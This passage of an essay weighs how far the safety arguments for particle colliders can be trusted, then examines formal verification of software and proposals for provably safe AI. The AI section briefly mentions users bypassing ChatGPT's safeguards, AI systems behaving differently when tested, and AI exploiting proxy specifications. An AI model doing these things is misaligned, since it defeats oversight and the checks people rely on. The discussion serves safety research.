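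The Moon provided a check on this reasoning, because it has no atmosphere to shield it and its surface contains iron. Energetic iron nuclei from space have hit lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But cosmic rays hit stationary nuclei, so the products tend to fly onward at great speed and may break up in the lunar soil, whereas RHIC's beams collide head-on and can leave products nearly at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. They then calculated the bound under different assumptions about which collisions count as comparable. The lower energy in their comparison is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and "gold" includes other nuclei of similar weight.

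| Collisions treated as comparable | Effective number on the Moon | Bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

The bound disappears as the comparison gets closer to the collisions RHIC would produce. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. Those judgments are reasonable, but they come from theory, and the Moon's survival was supposed to be a check on theory.

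Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, looked for a closer natural match to collider conditions in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They considered the worst case, in which strangelets form only at low speed relative to the collision's centre of mass. All the strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then move too fast to survive. But two cosmic rays sometimes collide almost head-on in open space, as the beams do at RHIC, and the products are slow.

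Write *p* for the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that over 10 billion years, cosmic-ray collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would sweep up about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. One strangelet would destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova. Averaged over the 10 billion years, a galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, or 0.005 a year, and would have noticed if strangelets added another 0.0025 a year. Therefore *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is below 2 in 100 million.

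This bound has gaps as well. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage at RHIC, more than a ten-millionth of a second, but decay long before a star could form around it. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) and found more gaps. Dar and colleagues had assumed that strangelets survive collisions if they move at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound varies inversely with the cube of that speed, so if the true limit were a hundredth, the bound would rise a thousandfold to 2 in 100,000. Kent also argued that positive strangelets might not be harmless inside the Sun, where pressure would overcome the repulsion. A strangelet could reach the Sun if engineers reused contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft.

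A strangelet would need an odd combination of properties to escape both the lunar and the stellar bound. But Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

### Would the bound itself be acceptable?

Kent's larger complaint was about how the physicists interpreted their numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but the limit they had derived allowed for one dangerous strangelet, on average, in a run of that length. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

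Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, later suggested how such a mistake could happen. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, then on the panel's assumptions the Moon should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. Its chance of surviving would have been *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so its survival seems very reassuring. But if the risk at RHIC is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and its chance of surviving is *e*⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size. Excluding risks with 95% confidence would make every bound about three times as high, by the same rule of three that applies to machines that have never failed a test.

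Kent stressed that these were bounds, not estimates, and he thought the true risk was zero if current theory is correct. But someone who relies on a bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk equalled it. A risk of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths. The bound of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. Kent doubted that the authorities would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain deaths of the expected number of people.

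The bound from Dar and colleagues compared even less favourably with ordinary safety rules. British guidelines on nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above about one in a million of an accident that might kill around five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and the bound is 2 million times higher. Kent also calculated a limit that included future people. If 10 billion people live at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year.

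Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others involved in the decision suggested comparing the risk with that of an extinction-level asteroid impact, which has a probability of perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. He took the benefits of physics more seriously, since a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives. But those benefits would be a reason to accept the risk, whereas the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible.

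The best answer from Jaffe and colleagues was that they did not consider the bounds central, because theory already excluded a dangerous strangelet. Inventing a strangelet that would have left the Moon intact does not make one more likely to exist. Kent accepted that this position might be defensible, but Brookhaven had publicised a different one. He understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. The panel dropped its reassuring descriptions of the bounds after he criticised them, and said that it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

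Both sides seem partly right. The arithmetic shows that 2 in 100 million is too high to be reassuring by itself. But 120 is an upper limit on the expected deaths, and calculating it does not weaken the theoretical reasons for thinking the true number is far lower.

### Repairing the comparison with dense stars

When CERN prepared to start the LHC, most of the worry shifted back to black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the reasons for dismissing this risk had changed. In 1999 physicists had said that colliders could not make black holes at all. Newer theories then suggested that space might have extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. CERN answered in a 2003 report that these would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation,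 which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Hardly any physicists doubted the prediction, but nobody had observed the process.

The Earth's survival under cosmic rays did not show that black holes made by the LHC would be safe, for the same reason as with strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it might pass straight through the planet, whereas the LHC could make one slow enough to stay.

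Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first gave reasons to expect the black holes to decay. If colliding quarks can form a black hole, then quantum mechanics should allow it to turn back into ordinary particles, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then supposed that it does not decay. Most such black holes would begin with an electric charge, and charged ones would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if cosmic rays had made them, so the survival of both would be good evidence of safety. This argument would not cover a black hole that was both stable and neutral, but the process that would neutralise it depends on principles much like those behind Hawking radiation.

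They nonetheless assumed that black holes could be stable and neutral, and calculated how fast one would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to become dangerous. If it is larger, the Earth might be destroyed sooner. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of burnt-out stars, are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have made many such black holes there, and if the distance were above about 1.5 nanometres, they would have consumed stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two arguments overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible distance.

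Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions throughout, as LA-602 had done. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in dense stars. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would, and allowed for the magnetic fields that keep some rays from reaching a dense star. Using dense stars repairs the cosmic-ray argument because they would capture fast-moving black holes that might pass through the Earth.

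The supernova bound on strangelets is weaker for the LHC, because cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller there, which raises the bound from 2 in 100 million to roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Ellis and colleagues instead relied mainly on measurements from RHIC, which by then had been running for several years. The particles it produced fitted a simple model in which the yield depends on temperature and on the density of protons and neutrons. The model predicts that strangelets, if they exist, would be rarer at the LHC than at RHIC.

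### Evidence that only survivors can see

Even if the natural collisions match the artificial ones perfectly, the Earth's survival is problematic as evidence of safety, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. They would find that their planet had survived whether such disasters were common or rare. This bias is called an observer selection effect.

Observer selection affects the evidence on the three dangers differently. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, note that people could have survived the destruction of other planets, unless it would also have led to Earth's destruction. The survival of every planet from Mercury to Neptune, and of stars more than 10 billion years old, is therefore useful evidence against the dangers from black holes and strangelets. But a collapse of empty space would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody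 could see it coming or observe that it had happened elsewhere. The bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ came from 10⁴⁷ collisions in our own past, and we would not exist to observe that record if one of them had triggered a collapse.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. If such collapses destroy any given region of space at a constant rate, once every *τ* years on average, the chance that a region lasts for a time *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom compared this with an estimate of when habitable planets form and ruled out a *τ* below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, because the Earth's late formation would then be very surprising. The natural rate is therefore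 at most about one in a billion a year. They then used the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which gives a bound of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders.

The first version mistakenly applied this reasoning to every kind of catastrophe. Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, explained that an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, so a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early. A planet's formation date is therefore not evidence of how common asteroids are. The corrected paper thanks Kent and applies the reasoning only to the collapse of empty space, which would also destroy the gas from which later planets would have formed.

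Kent's other objection, which still matters, is that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the natural rate is only 10 times the collider rate, not 1,000 times. The bound would then be 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 0.6 expected deaths a year in a population of 6 billion. He also thought it contentious to call even 10⁻¹² reassuringly small.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

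RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect. That delay matters for every bound in this section, because an estimate that puts a risk at one in a billion is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, then either the argument was sound or it was flawed, and it cannot have been both. The total probability is therefore the sum of the two cases:

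P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Here P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, which is what a safety report calculates. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A proof of impossibility sets P(*X* | *A*) to zero but does not change the second term.

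To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues separate three sources of error. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium. Or someone may slip in the calculation, as when a mix-up between imperial and metric units destroyed a Mars probe in 1999. The argument is sound only if all three are in order, so

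P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Journals formally retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The supernova argument has around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound the argument produced.

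For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of catastrophe had to stay below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. They generously put the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report at 1 in 10,000. If the report had such a flaw, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below 0.15%. They could not see how anyone could be sure of that without a further argument, and concluded that the report should not settle the question.

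Such an argument may be easier to find than they suggest. Most flaws do not make the conclusion false. The selection effect, for example, weakened the evidence from RHIC's report but gave no reason to think the machine dangerous. One way to estimate the missing number is to list what would still have to go wrong. If Giddings and Mangano's argument is flawed, the Earth is in danger only if extra dimensions exist at the right scale, the black holes fail to decay, and they stay neutral and grow quickly. For illustration, let these chances be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, each estimated assuming that the argument is flawed and the earlier conditions hold. Together they give one in a million, far below 0.15%. Multiplying by a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw gives 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.65 expected deaths.

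But the phrase "on the assumption that the argument is flawed" matters, because the probabilities of the conditions depend on the flaw. An arithmetic error would not change the chance that black holes decay, but if physicists had misunderstood gravity itself, several of the conditions could become more likely at once. We can't estimate the probability from past experience either. Every earlier collider has left the world intact, but anyone alive to look back would see that record however high the risk had been.

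Independent arguments help because the safety case fails only if all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in the other to 1 in 10, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the risk of error by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. The layers in Giddings and Mangano's case are not equally independent. The first two are closely related, because a black hole can lose its charge only by a process much like the one that would make it evaporate. The third depends mostly on how matter behaves at larger distances and on the ages of stars, so it protects better than the second against a mistake about Hawking radiation.

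This reasoning does not imply that we should avoid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues point out that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They admit that their own argument might also contain an error. But someone who is 90% sure that it does should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million, because there is a 10% chance that the argument is right and the risk is one in a million.

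### Whether the reviews were meant to reassure

Some critics thought the physicists had not really been trying to find out whether the machines were safe. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, compared the RHIC review with LA-602 and charged that the RHIC review had been written to reassure the public. LA-602 ends by calling for further work, while the RHIC panel saw no reason for delay. The director had asked the panel to collect "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario, which is not quite the same as asking whether the machine was safe. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the original, uncorrected report. Johnson reports that John Ellis, who had worked on CERN's review, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and that their result was a "foregone conclusion".

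Physicists who are already convinced by a theory, however, will naturally regard the answer as a foregone conclusion, and they may be right. The revised RHIC report also includes the case in which the lunar bound disappears, which would be odd to include in a piece of public relations. Its reasoning was published, so Kent could find the mistakes and the physicists could correct them, whereas LA-602 stayed secret for decades. The motive for a report affects how likely it is to contain an unnoticed error, and so belongs in P(not *A*), but it is not evidence about whether strangelets exist.

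Judges have to decide disputes about collider safety without being able to check the physics. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considers what a court should do when someone asks it to halt a collider. Opponents of the LHC had gone to court, but no judge had ruled on the merits. Johnson argues that courts can and should assess these risks anyway. A judge can notice, without understanding extra dimensions, that a laboratory has kept calling a machine safe while changing its reasons. Such a change is evidence about how reliable the earlier assurances were, though it doesn't prove that the machine is dangerous, since the later reasons, from Giddings and Mangano, were better than the earlier ones.

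Kent, and later Ord and colleagues, recommended appointing a second team to attack the case for safety. Kent also wanted laboratories to settle on an acceptable bound on the risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Four of the five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety in 2008 worked in CERN's theory division.

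## Formal proofs about software and AI systems

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, and a computer checks every step. The check can catch nearly all the mistakes in the reasoning behind a safety argument, but it can't catch a wrong theory or an incomplete model. The method suits software well because a program already consists of exact instructions.

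A verification has three parts. The specification states exactly what the system must do or must never do. The model describes the machine and surroundings that the system depends on. The proof shows that the system always meets the specification if the model is right.

For example, a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller on request, and its specification is that the total for the day must never exceed 100 milligrams. The program keeps a running total, *t*, which starts at 0. When someone requests *r* milligrams, the program works out *t* + *r*. If the sum is at most 100, the pump delivers the dose and the program sets *t* to the sum. Otherwise, the pump refuses the request.

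The proof that this works starts with the total at 0, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards. This is because the total stays the same if the pump refuses, and if the pump delivers, the new total is *t* + *r*, which the program has just found to be at most 100. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests. Testing could not cover every case, because if *t* and *r* are 64-bit numbers, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs to try.

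Every step of the proof is valid, but its model of the processor can be wrong, because it treats *t* and *r* as ordinary whole numbers. A cheap processor might store each number in 8 bits, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so that a larger sum starts again from 0. Suppose the patient has had 90 milligrams and a faulty keypad requests 200. The sum should be 290, but the processor gets 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below 100, the pump delivers all 200 milligrams.

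The specification has gaps too. A pump that never delivered anything would satisfy it. The specification also ignores any painkillers the patient took at home, and 100 milligrams might be too much for a child. The program that checks the proof could also contain an error, though this is less likely because such programs can be very short.

### What proof has achieved in practice

The operating-system kernel seL4 is one of the best-known verified programs. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart, so an error in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In 2009 a team in Australia reported a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of code, written in the programming language C, always follow a detailed specification, which implies that the kernel never crashes. The proof also rules out whole classes of common mistakes. For example,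 seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that the kernel has no buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers often exploit, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The proof does not cover about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors, or the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. A separate proof that secrets do not leak applies only to the channels in the model. The team knows that the model omits some, such as the time that operations take, from which one program might infer another's secrets. There will always be some assumptions about the physical world that people have to check by other means.

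Such a list is still useful, because reviewers can concentrate on a few specific points instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The team has also shortened the list. The original proof depended on the compiler translating the C code into machine code correctly. For some processors, automatic tools now prove that the machine code matches the C.

Every compiler that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes their tool, Csmith, which writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler probably contained an error. Over three years they reported more than 325 errors to the developers of 11 compilers.

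One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six errors that led to wrong code, all in the "front end", which the proof did not cover. Two other tests produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. As with the pump, the model of the processor had left out a limit. Here the developers had expected a later program to catch the problem, and it did. In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no errors in the middle part of CompCert, which reorganises code to make it faster, although every other compiler had errors there.

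*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that had been proved correct and found 16 errors. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow rules that keep the copies consistent even if messages go missing or a machine crashes. Eleven of the errors were in the "shim layer", the mostly unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, one system deleted its old backup before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose data. Three errors were in the verification tools, and some of these could make a tool approve an incorrect program.

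The other two were in specifications. One system, IronFleet, had code that kept it from carrying out the same request twice. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable this protection, the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the applications running on the system could handle duplicates themselves.

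Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the protocols during more than eight months of work and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result agrees with the CompCert result. In both studies the proved parts held up well, and the problems were mostly where they met something unproved. These connecting parts are often only a few hundred lines long, so they are a good place to focus testing. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detect 13 of the 16 errors. One tool breaks the program on purpose and checks whether the proof then fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak.

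Verifying only the design of a system and letting programmers write the code by hand takes less work but gives less protection. Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, found errors in programs that implement the Raft protocol, even though Raft has a formal specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* explains that the code is only as good as the programmers' assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete. The company has an interest in saying so, but Fonseca and colleagues reached similar conclusions about specifications.

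A flaw in Wi-Fi security affected far more people. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium reported a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had proved years earlier that the messages two devices exchange when they connect keep the encryption key secret. That result was still true, since the attack did not reveal the key. But the proofs did not cover when a device starts using the key. A device could start again with a key it was already using, which reset a counter that must never repeat. The weakness was in the standard itself, so it affected even devices that followed it correctly.

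### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give people much confidence in programs. Mathematicians trust a theorem only after other mathematicians have read the proof, taught it and used the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof about a program is long and dull, so nobody will read it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis added that the specification of a real system would be very complicated, and that people must use informal judgement to turn what they want into a specification.

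Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, dismissed De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper as a political pamphlet. A better reply is that a computer can check a proof however dull it is, so people only have to trust the checking program. Experience since then mostly supports this reply, since verified systems have rarely failed because of a false step in a proof. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right about specifications, which people still need to read, argue about and test. Lipton's blog later discussed the CompCert results in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

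The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof is about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process. Logic alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do, he concluded, so program verification in the strict sense is impossible. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had distorted what people in the field did.

Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do, and the seL4 team says much the same about its own work. Proofs are still worth doing, just as it is worth calculating the load on a bridge, which also involves reasoning about a model. The value of either depends on how well the model fits the real thing. Processors fit their models unusually well because manufacturers build them to behave like abstract machines. Fetzer's objection is much more serious for systems whose safety depends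 on how people respond to them, because nobody designed patients, crowds or economies to fit a model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI only if it provably meets requirements that humans specify. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work. People could require the AI to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple program could check the proof, so nobody would need to understand how the AI thinks. The approach relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find.

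*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) broadens this idea. Its proposal has the same three parts as any verification, but the model must describe how the AI's actions affect the world. Each part can be weaker or stronger.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full |
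| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets | Rules in formal logic |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers once a system is risky or capable enough. They argue that testing alone can't meet that burden, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade, an improvement that Dalrymple and colleagues credit to better engineering theory. This supports their case for theory, but the theory did not consist of machine-checked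 proofs about everything that might happen to a bridge.

Despite its name, the proposal allows for uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that an AI will stay safe for *n* steps if the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the probability of staying safe is then at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the AI has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37% for 10,000. To limit the risk to one in a million over a million steps, *ε* would have to be about one in a trillion. The value of *ε* has to come from evidence about how well the model fits the world, not from the proof, so the "guarantee" is a risk bound that depends partly on testing.

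This is one reason why Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup if the world model starts to make wrong predictions. The backup must also be safe, because nobody can just turn off the controller of a moving car. Operators could also authorise the AI for a short period at a time, which keeps *n* small. The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true, and monitoring is a way to check them. This answers a critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, and objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

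### Can anyone model people and biology?

The most important objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers already use formal verification in demanding projects, but only for the software. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to check the onboard programs for faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

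Dickson's main example is biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify that the risk of harm from a given genetic sequence is below some limit. Dickson argues that a model would have to simulate the human body over years to predict how a new virus would affect people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed starting measurements. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

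A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which would require a precise definition of those pathogens but not a simulation of the body. The reader is right that this is much easier, but the same paper also proposes the harder version that Dickson criticised. The easier version also proves much less, because it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

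For things that are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then cover every one. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who might run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second could cover 6 metres in that time. The car is provably safe, without any theory of human psychology, if it slows down whenever someone ahead is within 6 metres of its path.

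But the car could hardly ever drive at that speed in a city, because there are people on the pavement. Engineers could assume that pedestrians rarely run into the road, but then the proof would not cover the ones who do. The problem is worse for a system that talks to people. Almost any advice could lead to harm if the model allows every possible reaction to it, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as suited to AI that might be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter there asked how anyone could build a model that safely covers how people think. Another called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both reliable and informative.

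Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. Neither answer is fully convincing. Testing uses the real world, so it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in a model. And an AI might know enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone knowing enough to rule out all harmful plans. But making assumptions explicit is valuable, because regulators and critics can then challenge them.

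A related doubt, raised by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This problem seems less serious. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

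### Specifying what counts as safe

Even a perfect world model would not specify what the AI should avoid. People disagree about how to define "harm" and about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it would be difficult to write a formal rule against harmful advice. Engineers could substitute something measurable for harm, but one of Shah's critics warned that a capable AI might exploit the substitute. Another pointed out that a machine-checked proof still depends on an informal translation of "beneficial" into mathematics.

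A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can fully specify the part of a car that recognises pedestrians, because it is hard to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, but it is fairly easy to specify that the car must not hit anything. AI could also help to write specifications by suggesting rules and finding cases where two versions of a specification give different answers, though people would still have to decide which answer was right.

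### Network size and the cost of proof

Neural networks raise a further difficulty because nobody writes the final program, so a proof has no design to follow. A network consists of many simple units connected by numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

A tiny network shows why size matters. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs *x* − *y* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Another does the same with *y* − *x*, and the network adds the two outputs. Suppose the sum must never exceed 1.5. A quick method finds the maximum output of each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method shows only that the sum is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the network safe. A slower method checks the case where *x* is larger separately from the case where *y* is larger. Only one unit is active in each case, so the sum never exceeds 1. But the number of cases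 can double with every unit. A network with 30 units could have 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion, and large AI models have vastly more units.

Verification tools combine quick bounds with case-by-case checks. Researchers have used them mostly for narrow questions, such as whether slight changes to a photograph could alter how a network classifies it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, said that even a small model with a few billion weights is far beyond what such tools can usefully verify. He added that computers round numbers, so a proof that treats the weights as exact may not apply to the real network.

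Dalrymple and colleagues can partly avoid this problem, because their verifier may check what the AI produces, such as a program, instead of the AI itself. But Hatfield-Dodds objected that when the output is an action in the world, this just moves the difficulty to the world model. He would prefer developers to spend the time working out directly which threats they face and why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

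A long-standing objection to formal verification is that it is expensive. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still disagree about whether such proofs are practical beyond a few expensive projects where lives are at stake. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the burden is currently very high but expect AI to reduce it. They suggest training an AI that only interacts with a proof checker and knows little beyond mathematics and computer science. It could be very good at proofs without being in a position to do much harm.

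AI has become better at writing formal proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how his group trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He called this a toy example, and addition is unusually easy to specify.

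AI-written proofs weaken the objection about effort more than the objection about world models. Dickson agreed that AI was likely to help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help much with modelling and specification. Experts have spent millions of hours on those problems, so Dickson doubted that AI of human ability would solve them quickly. Dickson also thought that waiting for more capable AI would be too late. This may underestimate what a very large number of human-level AIs could do by working without rest. But producing proofs faster wouldn't supply the biological measurements that Dickson found lacking.

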